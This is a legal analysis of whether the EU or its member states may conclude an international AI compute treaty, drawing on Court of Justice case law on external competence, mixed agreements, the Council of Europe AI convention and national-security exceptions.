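All three steps test whether separate action by the member states could stop EU rules from working uniformly. The clearest example is Opinion 1/13, from 2014, on the Hague Convention on child abduction, which lets each existing party decide whether to accept a new member. An EU regulation on abductions between member states relied on that convention. If Spain accepted Morocco's accession and France did not, a case involving all three countries could fall under different rules depending on which court heard it. The Court held that only the EU could decide whether to accept a new member, even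 though only states can be parties to the convention. A compute cluster that spans a border could cause a similar problem if only one of the two countries had joined the AI treaty.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The only AI precedent is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which requires parties to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries and is separate from the EU. All 27 EU countries belong to it and could in principle have joined the convention individually.

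The AI Act was still a draft when talks on the convention started in 2022. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), which draws on interviews with participants, found that Commission officials deliberately slowed the talks while they waited for a mandate from the member states. The mandate came in November 2022, and serious negotiations began only the following spring. The Commission wanted to avoid conflicts between the convention and the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the signing* (2024), the EU negotiated on the ground that the convention was likely to affect common rules. The AI Act was the main set of these rules, but Parliament and Council adopted it only in June 2024, about nineteen months after the mandate and three months after the negotiators had agreed the convention's text.

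The Commission proposed that the EU sign alone, because the convention and the AI Act "coincide" in whom they bind and what they cover. In early July, *EU's signature of world's first AI treaty faces delay amid deadlock* (Bertuzzi, 2024) reported a clash between the Commission and EU countries over who had the competence to sign. Most member states doubted that the EU would be ready for the signing ceremony in September.

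The Council of the EU's *Council Decision on the signing, on behalf of the European Union* (2024) reflects the compromise. In its recitals, the numbered paragraphs that give the reasons for an EU act, the Council claims only that the two texts coincide "to a large extent". This wording is close to the Court's own and easier to defend than the Commission's. The Council also added reservations about security, votes and future treaties that were not in the Commission's proposal. The EU signed the treaty on 5 September 2024.

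Formal approval took much longer. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the conclusion* (2025) followed that June and compared the convention with the AI Act in more detail. Both define an AI system in the same way, following the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. They contain similar duties on risk assessment, record-keeping and telling people they are dealing with a machine. They also have similar exclusions for national security, military uses and research. For the legal test, the Commission cited Case C-114/12, Opinion 1/13 and Opinion 3/15.

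Parliament gave its consent on 11 March 2026, by 455 votes to 101 with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). On 21 April, EU ministers approved the convention in Decision 2026/1080, using Article 114 because it is also the main legal basis of the AI Act. Under the decision, only the EU becomes a party, although CADE's *European Union ratifies Council of Europe AI convention* describes member states as parties too.

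The decision allows implementation only through the AI Act and other EU law, so a member state cannot carry out the convention through a separate national law. Its authorities still have a role because they enforce much of the AI Act. The convention also lets each party choose whether to apply its duties directly to companies. The EU declared that it would do so, through the AI Act, for companies that put AI systems on the market, make them available or use them.

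### What the member states held back

The governments accepted exclusive competence for this convention but tried to limit the consequences. The Council of the European Union repeated in the 2026 decision that national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state. At meetings of the convention's parties, the Commission should therefore not discuss or take a position on AI activities that protect national security.

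Hoxtell traces this limit to the negotiations on the AI Act. The Commission's original draft exempted military uses but not national security, and the member states insisted on exempting that too. They then gave the Commission no mandate to cover national security in the convention, although the United States wanted it included. The United States argued that countries such as China could otherwise join while ignoring human rights in their security services.

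The parties to the convention meet in a conference that can recommend how to interpret it and consider amendments. With only one vote there, the EU would have the same voting weight as Andorra, so the decision commits it to seek 27 votes, one for each member state. The Commission would cast them after coordinating with the governments. Any other party could block the 27 votes, because the conference will adopt its voting rules by consensus within a year of the convention's entry into force. If the other parties refuse, the Commission should propose that the member states join alongside the EU. Article 2(1) TFEU allows the EU to empower them to do this in a field of exclusive competence.

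Twenty-four governments voted in August 2024 for the decision to sign the convention, and three abstained, according to the Council of the EU's *End of written procedure* (2024). A qualified majority was enough. Portugal put on record its view that the convention concerned shared competences outside Article 3(2), especially in matters that the AI Act excludes. It argued that the convention does not fully exclude national security, since security activities are still expected to respect international law and democratic institutions. Portugal considered it most important to have all 27 votes.

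France was more worried about what would happen if the EU failed to get 27 votes. It insisted that the Commission would then have to let the member states join, and warned that it would otherwise examine "all appropriate steps". In its own statement, the Commission promised only to "consider other appropriate courses of action". By June 2025, it had moved closer to the French position. In the explanation attached to its proposal for concluding the convention, the Commission states that it "will propose" letting the member states join if the EU does not get the 27 votes.

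An AI treaty would revive this argument. Under the *Tentative Draft*, France could lose its guaranteed council seat as well as its vote.

In Recital 8, the Council stated that the EU should assess the division of competences for any later agreement, "including in the area of AI", in light of that agreement's specific features. A recital cannot change Article 3(2), and the Court would have required a separate assessment anyway, but any government that opposes an EU-only AI treaty could cite this one. The Commission could not rely on the convention alone to claim that only the EU may now conclude international agreements on AI.

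### A cluster treaty under the AI Act as it stands

The convention fell to the EU because it closely resembled the AI Act. A treaty that required owners to declare their computing clusters would not fall to the EU on that basis, because the Act doesn't cover owners of hardware. Such a treaty would also cover research and training long before any product reaches the market, and possibly military clusters, which the convention and the Act both exclude. Portugal's objection would therefore be considerably stronger than it was against the convention.

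EU energy law, which a lawyer for the Commission might cite, overlaps too little with compute reporting under an AI treaty to meet the Court's test. It requires operators to report the energy use of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment, but three servers with eight H100s each draw only about 30 kilowatts, and operators do not have to list their AI chips in these reports. The EU could also pass a cluster law under Article 114, but an unused power to legislate does not count, because the Court held in its opinion on a trade agreement with Singapore (2/15) that the founding treaties themselves are not "common rules".

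Under current law, the member states could conclude a treaty whose only duty was to declare clusters. The EU could probably join too, but it could not exclude the member states.

Unlike the declarations, the MIRI draft's ban on training runs above 10^24 operations might fall under the EU's exclusive competence. The AI Act allows companies to sell models trained with ten times as much computation, provided they meet certain duties. According to one of its recitals, the Act also prevents member states from restricting the development, marketing and use of AI systems unless it authorises them to do so. If Denmark accepted the ban on its own, it would be prohibiting business that EU law permits. This would give the EU a good claim to exclusive competence for the ban, although the Act's exemption for research would weaken that claim. The rules on exporting chips to other countries would probably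 also fall under the EU's exclusive competence, as part of trade policy.

Article 3(2) applies only "in so far as" common rules are affected, so one treaty can contain some duties that fall to the EU alone and others that do not. The usual solution is a mixed agreement, with both the EU and its member states as parties.

### After an EU cluster law

Suppose Parliament and Council had already adopted a regulation obliging every owner of more than 16 H100-equivalents to declare them, with the same contents and deadlines as the treaty. The regulation and the treaty would cover almost exactly the same area, at least for civilian clusters, and the regulation would leave the member states little choice. Only the EU could then take on the declaration duty. If Estonia and Finland ratified the treaty anyway, the Commission could take them to court, even if the treaty repeated the regulation word for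 word.

This matters even while the two texts agree, because they might not agree for long. If the head of the treaty body used the emergency power in the MIRI draft to lower the threshold to 8 H100-equivalents, Estonia would have to give the treaty body a declaration from a laboratory with ten H100s. The EU regulation would not oblige that laboratory to declare anything, so Estonia would have to break either the treaty or EU law.

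The wording of the EU law would matter as much as its existence. The law might, for example, set a threshold of 1,000 H100-equivalents instead of 16. If the EU intended this as the only threshold in Europe, owners of smaller clusters would have a right to be left alone. A member state that joined the treaty would take that right away, so the ERTA rule would probably apply. But if the law were a directive that set only minimum rules and allowed stricter national ones, a member state could lower its own threshold to 16 without breaching it. By the reasoning of Opinion 2/91, it could then probably still join the treaty. A government that wanted to keep its right to take part in the treaty would therefore have good reason to argue for minimum rules while the EU was negotiating the law.

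### While the law is only a proposal

The answer is least certain if the Commission has proposed a cluster law but Parliament and the Council have not yet adopted it. The Commission could cite Opinion 1/03, which refers to the foreseeable development of EU law, and the AI convention, for which it received a negotiating mandate long before the AI Act existed. This argument would be serious if Parliament and the Council had already agreed on the text and only the final votes remained.

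The argument for exclusive competence is weak when EU rules have only been proposed. The Court appears never to have based exclusive competence on proposals alone. In the cases described above, the EU already had rules in force, and likely changes to them were at most an additional consideration. Proposals can also fail, as when the Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw its draft directive on AI liability, more than two years after presenting it. If a proposal were enough, the Commission could take treaty powers away from the member states by publishing one, even if it were never adopted.

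The convention also gives the Commission only limited support. The Commission received its mandate to negotiate while the AI Act was still a draft, but the EU signed only after the Act had entered into force, so no court had to decide whether the draft alone would have been enough for the EU to conclude the convention without its member states.

The member states would still not be entirely free. Article 4(3) TEU requires them to cooperate sincerely with the EU, so they must not obstruct its work. In 2005 the Court ruled that Luxembourg should have consulted the Commission before bringing river shipping agreements with several eastern European countries into force, because the Council had already authorised the Commission to negotiate an EU agreement with them (C-266/03). This duty applied even though the EU had no exclusive competence. Similarly, if the Council authorised the Commission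 to negotiate an AI treaty, a member state that wanted to go ahead alone would at least have to consult the Commission, and might have to wait.

### How the order of events decides the matter

Whether member states may take on the treaty's declaration duty themselves depends on whether they ratify before the EU legislates. If the EU adopts its cluster law in March and the treaty opens for signature in June, only the EU may take on the duty. If all 27 member states ratify the treaty in March and the EU legislates in June, they have joined lawfully and remain bound to the other parties. But they could not accept new obligations on declarations without the EU's permission, and their own courts would have to apply the EU law over the treaty. Article 351 TFEU protects older treaties from EU law, but only those that a country concluded before 1958 or before it joined the EU. In 2022, the Court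 refused to extend this protection to later treaties (C-435/22). The EU would therefore have to write its law to fit the treaty, or leave 27 governments in breach of either the treaty or EU law.

If the EU adopts the law during the negotiations, member states might still be able to rely on the ERTA judgment to finish them. The Court allowed the six governments in that case to complete their negotiations because changing negotiators might have endangered the agreement. A government could make the same argument about talks with the United States and China, but it would be weaker today because other countries are now used to negotiating with the Commission.

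For the EU to have exclusive competence and join alone, its own law must exist before the treaty is concluded. But a cluster law adopted under Article 114 before a treaty was in prospect would be open to challenge. The EU would therefore have to adopt the law between the start of serious negotiations and ratification. Given how long the AI Act took, this would be possible only if the law was very short or the treaty process very slow.

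The EU can join a treaty alone even without exclusive competence. Where competence is shared, the Council can decide by qualified majority that the EU will exercise it, and Article 216(2) TFEU then makes the agreement binding on the member states. But this is a political choice, and for a treaty about strategic hardware it would fall to the same governments that fought for 27 votes in a human rights convention.

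Before the EU concluded the treaty, any member state could also ask the Court for an opinion under Article 218(11) TFEU, including on who has the power to conclude it. The Court took between about sixteen months and three years to answer the requests that led to Opinions 1/03, 1/13 and 3/15.

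## Mixed agreements, and treaties that only states can join

An AI treaty that covered both chip exports and cluster declarations would probably become a mixed agreement, to which both the EU and its member states are parties. The EU has joined many treaties this way, including the UN conventions on climate change and the law of the sea. Other countries then have up to 28 treaty partners for one territory and may not know which of them is responsible for which obligation. The existing AI treaty drafts admit only states, so the EU would have to act through its members, as it did with the Arms Trade Treaty.

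### When a treaty has to be mixed

An agreement must be mixed if an important part of it lies outside the EU's powers. If the EU has power over every part but shares some of that power with the member states, the Council makes a political choice about whether the agreement will be mixed. Advocate General Szpunar took this view in April 2017 in the dispute over the international rail convention (COTIF), arguing that EU law requires a mixed agreement only if one part falls under the exclusive power of the member states and is not merely ancillary to the rest (Niedźwiedź 2019, *Case C-600/14 Germany v Council (OTIF)*).

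Three weeks later, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Opinion Free Trade Agreement EU and Singapore* (2017), known as Opinion 2/15, seemed to contradict him. The Court found that the EU had exclusive competence for most of the agreement but shared competence with its member states for some types of investment, such as buying shares without seeking control of the company. It concluded that the section protecting these investments "cannot be approved by the European Union alone". Many readers took this to mean that shared competence always makes an agreement mixed. A government answer published by the Oireachtas (2017), the Irish parliament, said that each member state would have to sign and conclude the Singapore agreement.

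The Court corrected this impression in December 2017, in its judgment on the rail convention. It explained that it had only been acknowledging the political fact that the Council had no majority for the EU to use the shared power alone. As Niedźwiedź summarizes the result, an agreement that falls under shared powers does not always have to be mixed.

A duty to declare civilian clusters would not force the member states to become parties, because it falls under shared competence. A duty to declare military clusters probably would, since governments are least willing to give up control over national security. A special tribunal might also require the member states' consent. In Opinion 2/15, the Court objected to letting foreign investors take a government to arbitration, because this removed disputes from national courts. Governments could raise the same objection if an AI treaty let a data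 centre company challenge an inspection before an international panel instead of a Dutch or Italian court.

Another passage in Opinion 2/15 might help the Commission. The Court treated clauses on notification, verification and the exchange of information as ancillary, which puts them under the same competence as the main duties they support. If the ban on large training runs fell under the EU's exclusive competence, the Commission could also claim competence over the declarations that support it, without waiting for an EU cluster law. This argument is probably too ambitious, because the clauses in the Singapore agreement mostly organised contacts between governments, whereas a duty to declare clusters would burden every private owner of a cluster above the threshold.

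A treaty's wording can also require a mixed agreement. In 2018, the Court ruled on proposals for Antarctic marine reserves that the Commission had wanted to submit in the EU's name alone (C-626/15). It held that the EU could not exclude its member states, even where it could otherwise have used a shared power alone, because the Antarctic convention did not give organisations like the EU fully independent status. If an AI treaty let the EU join only alongside its member states, the Council would likewise be unable to choose for the EU to join alone.

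### Up to 27 national ratifications

A mixed agreement needs the Council's decision, the European Parliament's consent, and ratification by each member state under its own constitution, which usually requires a vote in parliament. In Belgium, regional parliaments may also have to approve. According to McGuireWoods' *CJEU Opinion on EU-Singapore FTA May Impact Approach to Future Trade Agreements*, the Commission proposed the EU's trade agreement with Canada (CETA) as a mixed one because various governments wanted this. In October 2016, the parliament of Wallonia, a region of about 3.6 million people, held up the signature for two weeks.

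Article 218(5) TFEU allows the Council to apply an agreement provisionally before all parties have ratified it. Most of CETA has applied on this basis since September 2017, while national parliaments took years to vote on it. Provisional application would help a compute treaty less. The Council can use it only for the EU's part, and each government would have to check whether its own constitution allows the same for the national part. An operator in Athens would also have no duty to file a declaration until a Greek or EU law required it.

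The EU and Singapore avoided the delay by splitting their agreement in two. The EU concluded the trade part alone, and it entered into force in November 2019. The investment part had to go through the national parliaments. Negotiators could split an AI treaty similarly, with one agreement on chip exports and training limits and another on declarations. But the declarations agreement would have to wait for the national parliaments, and nobody could verify the training limits until declarations showed where the clusters were.

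### If some member states stay out

Governments used to treat unanimity as a condition for mixed agreements, so the Council would wait for the "common accord" of all member states before concluding one for the EU. This delayed the EU's conclusion of the Istanbul Convention on violence against women, which it had signed in 2017. By November 2020 six member states had not ratified the convention, according to Agence Europe's *EU can conclude Istanbul Convention without common agreement of all Member States*, and the European Parliament had asked the Court whether the Council had to wait for them.

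In Opinion 1/19, from 2021, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the Council may wait to build the widest possible support, but may not require unanimity. A qualified majority (normally 15 of the 27 states, with 65% of the EU's population) can end the discussion and vote at any time. The EU joined the Istanbul Convention in 2023 although several member states had not joined. Under the same rule, a government that opposed an AI treaty could refuse to ratify its own part, but it could not stop the EU from joining.

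Suppose the EU joined for trade in chips only, 26 member states joined for declarations, and Ireland stayed out. Ireland would still have to respect the EU's commitments on exports, but it would not have to give the treaty body a register, even though data centres use more than a fifth of the country's electricity. During the Istanbul case, Greece and the Council warned of this kind of "patchwork of obligations". Such gaps are sometimes harmless. For example, Cyprus and Malta never joined the rail convention, which does not matter because neither has a railway.

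The Council could close the gap by deciding that the EU would also exercise the shared power over declarations. Ireland would then have to give its data to the EU even if it never ratified the treaty. The United States or China might insist on this, or on a rule that the treaty takes effect in Europe only once all 27 member states have joined. That rule would again give every national parliament a veto.

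### Who answers for a missing declaration

If a university in Leuven failed to declare its cluster, another party might complain to Belgium, to the EU or to both. International law does not let a party excuse a breach by pointing to its internal rules, including the division of powers inside the EU. The Court took a similar view in a 1994 case on development aid (C-316/91). Unless a mixed agreement provides otherwise, the EU and its member states are jointly liable to the other parties for every obligation under it.

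Joint liability suits the other parties because they can complain without first studying EU law. Governments dislike it because Belgium, for example, could be held liable for a register that only the EU can correct, and the EU for an inspection that Belgium failed to carry out. For this reason, several governments argued in the Istanbul case that the EU should not join before all its members had. The Court replied that possible liability towards other countries did not make it unlawful under EU law for the EU to join, but it did not decide who would be liable.

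Some treaties specify in advance whether the EU or its member states are responsible for a breach. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, whichever has competence over a matter is responsible for it, and any party may ask which that is. If the EU and its member states do not reply within a reasonable time, or contradict each other, they are jointly and severally liable, so the other party can hold any of them to the whole obligation. In 2015 the convention's tribunal advised seven West African countries on fishing agreements with the EU, which has exclusive competence over the conservation of fish stocks. It found that the EU, rather than its member states, would be liable for breaches of these agreements.

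The EU often submits a declaration of competence when it joins a treaty, to tell other parties who is competent. Such a declaration may still leave the division of competence unclear. The one for the rail convention, which Niedźwiedź quotes at length, states that the EU has exclusive competence where the convention may affect EU rules and shares competence elsewhere. It lists the relevant EU laws, but readers must assess each one to see how far it establishes common rules. The declaration also warns that EU competence is "subject to continuous development" and that the EU may act on new powers before it amends the text.

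Under the ERTA rule, a declaration starts to go out of date as soon as the EU passes another law. The EU made its declaration for the law of the sea convention in 1998 and has apparently never updated it, although the convention requires prompt notice of changes. In Opinion 1/19, the Court said that such a declaration sets out the limits of the EU's competences only "on an indicative basis".

A declaration for an AI treaty would go out of date especially fast. If the EU joined before it had a cluster law, the declaration would assign the register to the member states. Once Parliament and Council adopted a cluster law, the duty would move largely to the EU, possibly between two of the register's 90-day updates. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization handles such shifts by asking the EU and its members to state before each meeting which of them is competent, and which will vote, on every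 item. For a compute treaty, listing tasks would be more practical than listing powers. The EU could name the office that sends the register, the authority that receives inspectors and the one that imposes fines, and amend the list whenever a task moved.

### How the Court can enforce a mixed agreement

The Commission can take a member state to court for breaching a mixed agreement, even if the state would rather answer only to its treaty partners. In the leading case (C-239/03), a French hydroelectric power station was discharging so much fresh water and silt into the Étang de Berre, a saltwater lagoon near Marseille, that it damaged plants and animals. This breached a protocol on Mediterranean pollution that both France and the EU had joined.

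The Court ruled in 2004 that it had jurisdiction, rejecting France's argument that no EU law dealt with discharges of fresh water. EU law already covered most of the protocol's field, water pollution, and the EU had taken responsibility towards the other parties for the protocol's performance. France therefore had a duty to the EU as well to comply with the protocol, including on fresh water discharges, which EU legislation did not mention.

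This helps more with clusters if the EU has already legislated on them. With a cluster law in force, the Commission could sue a member state for an incomplete register and ask for fines if the state ignored the judgment. It could probably also act on details found only in the treaty, such as the connections between chips. Without such a law, a member state could argue that its declarations belonged to the national part of the agreement.

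Member states, by contrast, cannot freely use a treaty's own courts against each other. In 2001 Ireland took the United Kingdom, then an EU member, to arbitration under the law of the sea convention over a plant at Sellafield, on the Irish Sea, that made MOX nuclear fuel. The Court of Justice ruled in 2006 that Ireland had broken EU law (C-459/03). The relevant parts of the convention had become part of EU law, and what is now Article 344 TFEU reserves disputes about EU law between member states for the Court. The Court also held that Ireland should have consulted the EU institutions first.

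If the Netherlands suspected that Germany was hiding clusters from the treaty body, and EU law covered the declarations, it could ask the Commission to act or sue Germany at the EU Court of Justice under Article 259 TFEU, but it could not start arbitration under the AI treaty. The United States could start arbitration if the treaty provided for it. Negotiators from other countries may find it odd that the neighbours most likely to notice a hidden cluster could not use the treaty's procedure.

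### The duty to act together

The duty of sincere cooperation in Article 4(3) TEU also limits what member states may propose and how they may vote. Sweden breached this duty under the Stockholm Convention on long-lasting pollutants, a mixed agreement, when it proposed on its own in 2005 a worldwide ban on PFOS, a chemical used in firefighting foam and stain-resistant textiles. In discussions about which substances to nominate, the member states had decided not to propose PFOS yet, partly because of the financial consequences.

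The Court ruled against Sweden in 2010, although the EU had no exclusive competence in the matter (C-246/07). Sweden had departed from a common strategy, and its proposal could have led to new obligations for the whole EU. The Court inferred the strategy from the minutes and conclusions of Council meetings and did not require a formal decision.

A compute treaty could easily produce the same conflict. Denmark might want to propose to the treaty body that the threshold fall from 16 to 8 H100-equivalents. It could not do so on its own if the Council had already agreed to wait a year, even though each country would still file its own register. The rule gives the EU a single position, but it lets cautious governments hold back a country that wants stricter limits.

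The duty is stricter once the Council has adopted a formal position. In June 2014, according to the European Commission's *Rail transport*, Germany voted against two amendments to the rail convention that the Council had decided to support, and openly distanced itself from the EU's vote. In 2017 Germany lost its challenge to the Council's decision, and in 2019 the Court held that Germany's vote had been unlawful (C-620/16). A government that considers an EU position invalid can ask the Court to suspend it, but must follow it in the meantime.

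### If only states can join

The EU keeps its powers even when a treaty excludes it. The Court settled this in Opinion 2/91, on the chemicals convention of the International Labour Organization (ILO). Only states can be members of the ILO, but the Court held that the EU could exercise its powers through its member states, acting jointly in its interest. The Council did not authorise the member states to ratify the convention until 2014, more than twenty years after the opinion, and many have never ratified it.

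The procedure worked faster for the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international transfers of conventional weapons and which only states can join. Some of its provisions fell under the EU's exclusive competence because they concerned trade policy or the EU's internal rules on moving arms and explosives. Member states therefore needed an EU decision before they could ratify the treaty (Council of the European Union, *Council authorises member states to ratify the Arms Trade Treaty*, 2014).

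Eleven months after the UN General Assembly adopted the Arms Trade Treaty, the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 3 March 2014* (2014) authorised member states to ratify it "in the interests of the Union" for matters under the EU's exclusive competence. Member states needed no permission for the rest of the treaty. The Council relied on Article 2(1) TFEU for the authorisation and used the EU's internal market and trade powers, Articles 114 and 207, as the legal basis. The European Parliament had to consent.

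The MIRI draft would require a similar decision even now. Belgium could accept the duty to declare clusters on its own, but it would need EU authorisation to accept the rules on exporting chips and perhaps the ban on large training runs. The Council would have to prepare the decision during negotiations. If it waited eleven months, the 120-day deadline for the first register could pass before any EU country was able to join.

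A Council authorisation allows member states to ratify a treaty but does not require them to. Most EU countries ratified the Arms Trade Treaty in 2014, but Greece and Cyprus took until 2016. When the Council authorised member states in 2002 to join a convention on pollution from ships' fuel, it went further and told them to take the necessary steps within a reasonable time, if possible before the end of June 2006. For a compute treaty, the Council could set a common date for ratification so that no country gained from joining last.

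After ratification, the member states still could not vote freely. Peers (2014) notes that where the EU has exclusive external powers, member states may not act in ways that affect EU law, even in organisations the EU cannot join. The main example comes from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), which sets rules for shipping and admits only states. In 2005 Greece proposed to the IMO ways to check whether ships and ports complied with international security rules. An EU regulation had already made those rules part of EU law, and Greece had not obtained the EU's agreement.

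Greece complained that the Commission had refused to put its proposal on the agenda of the responsible EU committee. The Court ruled in 2009 that Greece had to follow the common rules even if the Commission had failed in its duties (C-45/07). By the same reasoning, once an EU cluster law existed, Finland could not propose a new reporting form to the treaty body on its own, even though Finland would be a party to the treaty and the EU would not.

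Instead, the Council would set a common position under Article 218(9) TFEU whenever the treaty body was about to adopt a decision with legal effects. Before the 2015 conference of the International Telecommunication Union, where only states vote, ministers agreed on a position in informal "conclusions". The EBU (2017), the association of Europe's public broadcasters, reports that the Court required a formal decision, which is binding and needs a qualified majority in the Council. A vote on the cluster threshold would also require a formal decision. If the head of the treaty body changed the threshold under the MIRI draft's emergency power, there would be no vote and so no EU position, but all 27 governments would have the same new duty.

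The arrangement gives Europe 27 votes in the *Tentative Draft*'s conference and keeps France on the treaty's council. The weakness is that the EU would control much of what the member states do without having any obligations to the treaty body. If the Council of the EU could not agree on a position, the 27 member states might have to stay silent, and the other parties would have no EU representative to hold responsible.

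### What a clause admitting the EU would have to settle

Many environmental treaties avoid these difficulties with a clause for "regional economic integration organisations", a term for bodies like the EU to which states have transferred powers. Under the Stockholm Convention's clause, which is typical, such an organisation may join but must declare the extent of its competence. If some of its members are also parties, the organisation and those members must agree on who performs which obligations, and they may not both exercise the same rights.

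An AI treaty would need more than a copy of this text. Under the Stockholm Convention, the EU has one vote for each member state that is a party, and it cannot vote if any of them does. If an AI treaty used this rule, the EU would have 27 votes if all its member states joined, 26 if Ireland stayed out, and none if the EU joined alone. A treaty that allowed the EU to join alone would need a different formula, such as the fixed 27 votes that the EU seeks under the Council of Europe's AI convention. It would also have to specify whether the EU could sit on a council with a limited number of seats, and whether France could then keep its own seat.

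If Germany and the EU each sent the treaty body a register, a cluster of 5,000 H100-equivalents in Frankfurt could be listed twice, which would overstate the number of chips in Europe. Serial numbers would reveal some duplicates, but the MIRI draft requires them only where available. It would be more dangerous if each assumed that the other had reported the cluster, because it would then appear in neither register. The clause should require exactly one register entry for each cluster and name the party that submits it. It should also count chips across the EU's internal borders, so that a cluster like the one in Aachen and Maastricht is not missed.

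Transfers need a similar rule. If both the EU and its members are parties, a lorry carrying servers from Belgium to the Netherlands might still count as an international transfer. The agreement by which the EU joined the rail convention contains a "disconnection clause", under which member states apply EU rules, where they exist, instead of the convention in dealings with each other. An AI treaty could include a similar clause for chips. Other parties would probably accept it only if EU law tracked the chips at least as well as the treaty would. Otherwise, they could lose track of a shipment between its arrival in Rotterdam and its final use in Warsaw.

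Access for inspectors is the hardest point, because the EU has no police force that could force entry to a building. When a company resists a Commission search in a competition case, the Commission relies on the national police and sometimes needs a warrant from a national court. If the EU were the only party to the treaty, it would promise access that only its member states could enforce. In nuclear safeguards, an agreement between the International Atomic Energy Agency, Euratom and the member states divides such tasks, while the Chemical Weapons Convention leaves them to the states.

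An AI treaty with an EU clause would have to specify who receives notice of an inspection, who may object to an individual inspector, who accompanies the team and who is in breach if inspectors are refused entry. The notice should go to Brussels and the national capital at the same time, since even a day's delay in forwarding it could give an operator time to disconnect servers. For the cluster in Aachen and Maastricht, inspectors would need to enter both buildings on the same day, with a German authority present in Aachen and a Dutch one in Maastricht.

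## Military and national security clusters

Armed forces and intelligence services also own AI chips, and governments will be reluctant to report those to anyone. EU law could probably require a private company to declare its cluster, even though the treaty's purpose is security, but it could not require a defence ministry to declare its own military cluster. Whether the law covered commercial clusters with military customers would depend largely on how Parliament and the Council worded it.

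### What the founding treaties reserve to the states

Under Article 4(2) TEU, national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". The article also obliges the EU to respect essential state functions, such as defending territory and maintaining law and order. It does not define national security or specify what happens when an ordinary EU law affects it, so the Court of Justice has had to decide these questions case by case.

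Article 346 TFEU contains two more specific exceptions. One allows a member state to take measures that it considers necessary for its essential security interests, if they are connected with making or trading arms. In a 2012 case about a turntable that the Finnish armed forces wanted for simulating combat (C-615/10), the Court held that equipment with much the same civilian uses counts as military only if its maker has specially designed or substantially modified it for military purposes. The exception would therefore rarely cover AI chips, because the chips armies use, such as H100s, are usually the same products that banks use.

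The other exception is more useful to a government that wants to keep clusters secret. It allows a member state to withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests, but the state cannot simply assert this. Finland had imported military equipment without paying customs duties to the EU, arguing partly that the paperwork could reveal secrets. In 2009 the Court ruled against it (C-284/05), because Finland had not proved that it needed the exemption and because the officials who handle such papers have a duty of confidentiality. The Court accepted that a government may still withhold a document, or parts of one, in exceptional cases.

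Article 346 protects member states only from duties under EU law. If Belgium ratified an AI treaty that covered military clusters, it could cite Article 346 to withhold details of them from the EU, but not from the treaty body.

The EU also has its own security role under Article 24 TEU, which extends its common foreign and security policy to "all questions relating to the Union's security". Member state governments normally decide unanimously in this field and cannot adopt legislative acts. Under Article 40 TEU, the Council may not use foreign policy to bypass Parliament on an internal market matter, nor may the Commission use internal market powers to take over foreign policy.

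### The AI Act's exclusion

The Commission's original draft of the AI Act excluded AI systems developed or used exclusively for military purposes. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL 2022) pointed out that neither the draft nor the foreign policy articles it referred to defined "military purposes". The final text does not define the term either, and Article 2(3) widens the exclusion to systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether a public body or a private company uses them.

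The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. If a company sells an image recognition system to both an air force and a police force, the system must comply with the Act, because police work is not an excluded purpose. The Act still does not apply to the air force's use of the system for defence. According to recital 24, it also does not apply when an army uses a system from the civilian market for military purposes, even without modifying it.

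This exclusion works tolerably for AI systems, because each has an intended purpose that its provider has to state. A server has no such purpose, and can analyse satellite images for the air force in the morning and train a chatbot in the afternoon. If Parliament and Council copied the exclusion word for word into a cluster law, a single civilian job would bring a whole cluster under the law, while a company that leased all its clusters to the army would have nothing to declare until the lease ended. Parliament and Council would at least have to set the period over which use is assessed, perhaps the 90 days between updates of the treaty body's register.

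In *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), the legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou argues that the exclusion conflicts with the Court's case law because it applies regardless of whether a state or a company is acting. This criticism has limited importance for a cluster law, because Parliament and Council could draw the line elsewhere in a new law. They can also choose to regulate less than the founding treaties allow, so the AI Act's exclusion is poor evidence of where the EU's powers end.

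### The argument that a compute treaty belongs to the states

A government that wanted to keep the EU out could argue that the AI treaty exists to prevent a catastrophe so large that preventing it is a matter of national security. On this argument, national security lies outside EU law, so only the member states can conclude and implement the treaty.

The MIRI draft treaty is clearly meant to stop the premature development of superintelligence, and it requires a register of chips only for that reason. An AI treaty might also affect trade in servers and the price of computing time, but no government would sign it for those effects.

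It is less certain whether this purpose counts as national security. In *La Quadrature du Net* (C-511/18, 2020), the Court defined national security as the protection of the state's essential functions and society's fundamental interests. This includes preventing activities that could seriously destabilise a country's basic political, economic or social order. An AI system that escaped human control could presumably cause such destabilisation.

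But the Court also distinguished national security from public security, which EU law regulates quite often. Vogiatzoglou explains that the two concepts protect similar interests but concern different threats. A threat to national security is severe and either present or foreseeable, whereas public security concerns a general and permanent risk of disturbances or serious crime. She considers this distinction hard to apply in practice.

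A permanent register looks more like a precaution against a general risk than a national security measure. A university does not threaten anyone by owning 17 H100s, and it would have to file the same declaration whether or not there was a crisis. A government would have a better case for invoking national security to justify an emergency measure, such as an order to shut down a cluster during a forbidden training run.

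The argument fails because national security does not lie entirely outside EU law. *La Quadrature du Net* concerned French and Belgian laws requiring telecoms companies to store data about their customers' calls and locations. On the same day, the Court of Justice of the European Union decided *Privacy International* (C-623/17), which concerned a British law requiring such companies to hand data over in bulk to the intelligence services. According to the Court's press release, several governments argued that the EU directive on privacy in electronic communications did not apply, because these laws served national security and Article 4(2) made that their sole responsibility.

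The Court disagreed, holding that a national security purpose does not by itself put a measure beyond EU law. Whether the EU directive applies depends on who has to act. It applies when the state obliges a company to store or forward data. If an intelligence service intercepts communications itself and imposes no duty on the company, the directive does not apply, and people must rely on national law and the European Convention on Human Rights for protection. The duty to declare a cluster falls on its operator. By this reasoning, EU law could govern a Lyon data centre company's duty to declare, even if French intelligence officers were the first to read the declaration.

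The two judgments leave open whether the EU could create a new duty for security reasons, because an EU directive already covered the telecoms companies and the Court had to decide only how far that directive reached. The earlier data retention ruling on Article 114 supports the EU's power to create such a duty, but the 2006 ruling on airline passenger records weighs against it.

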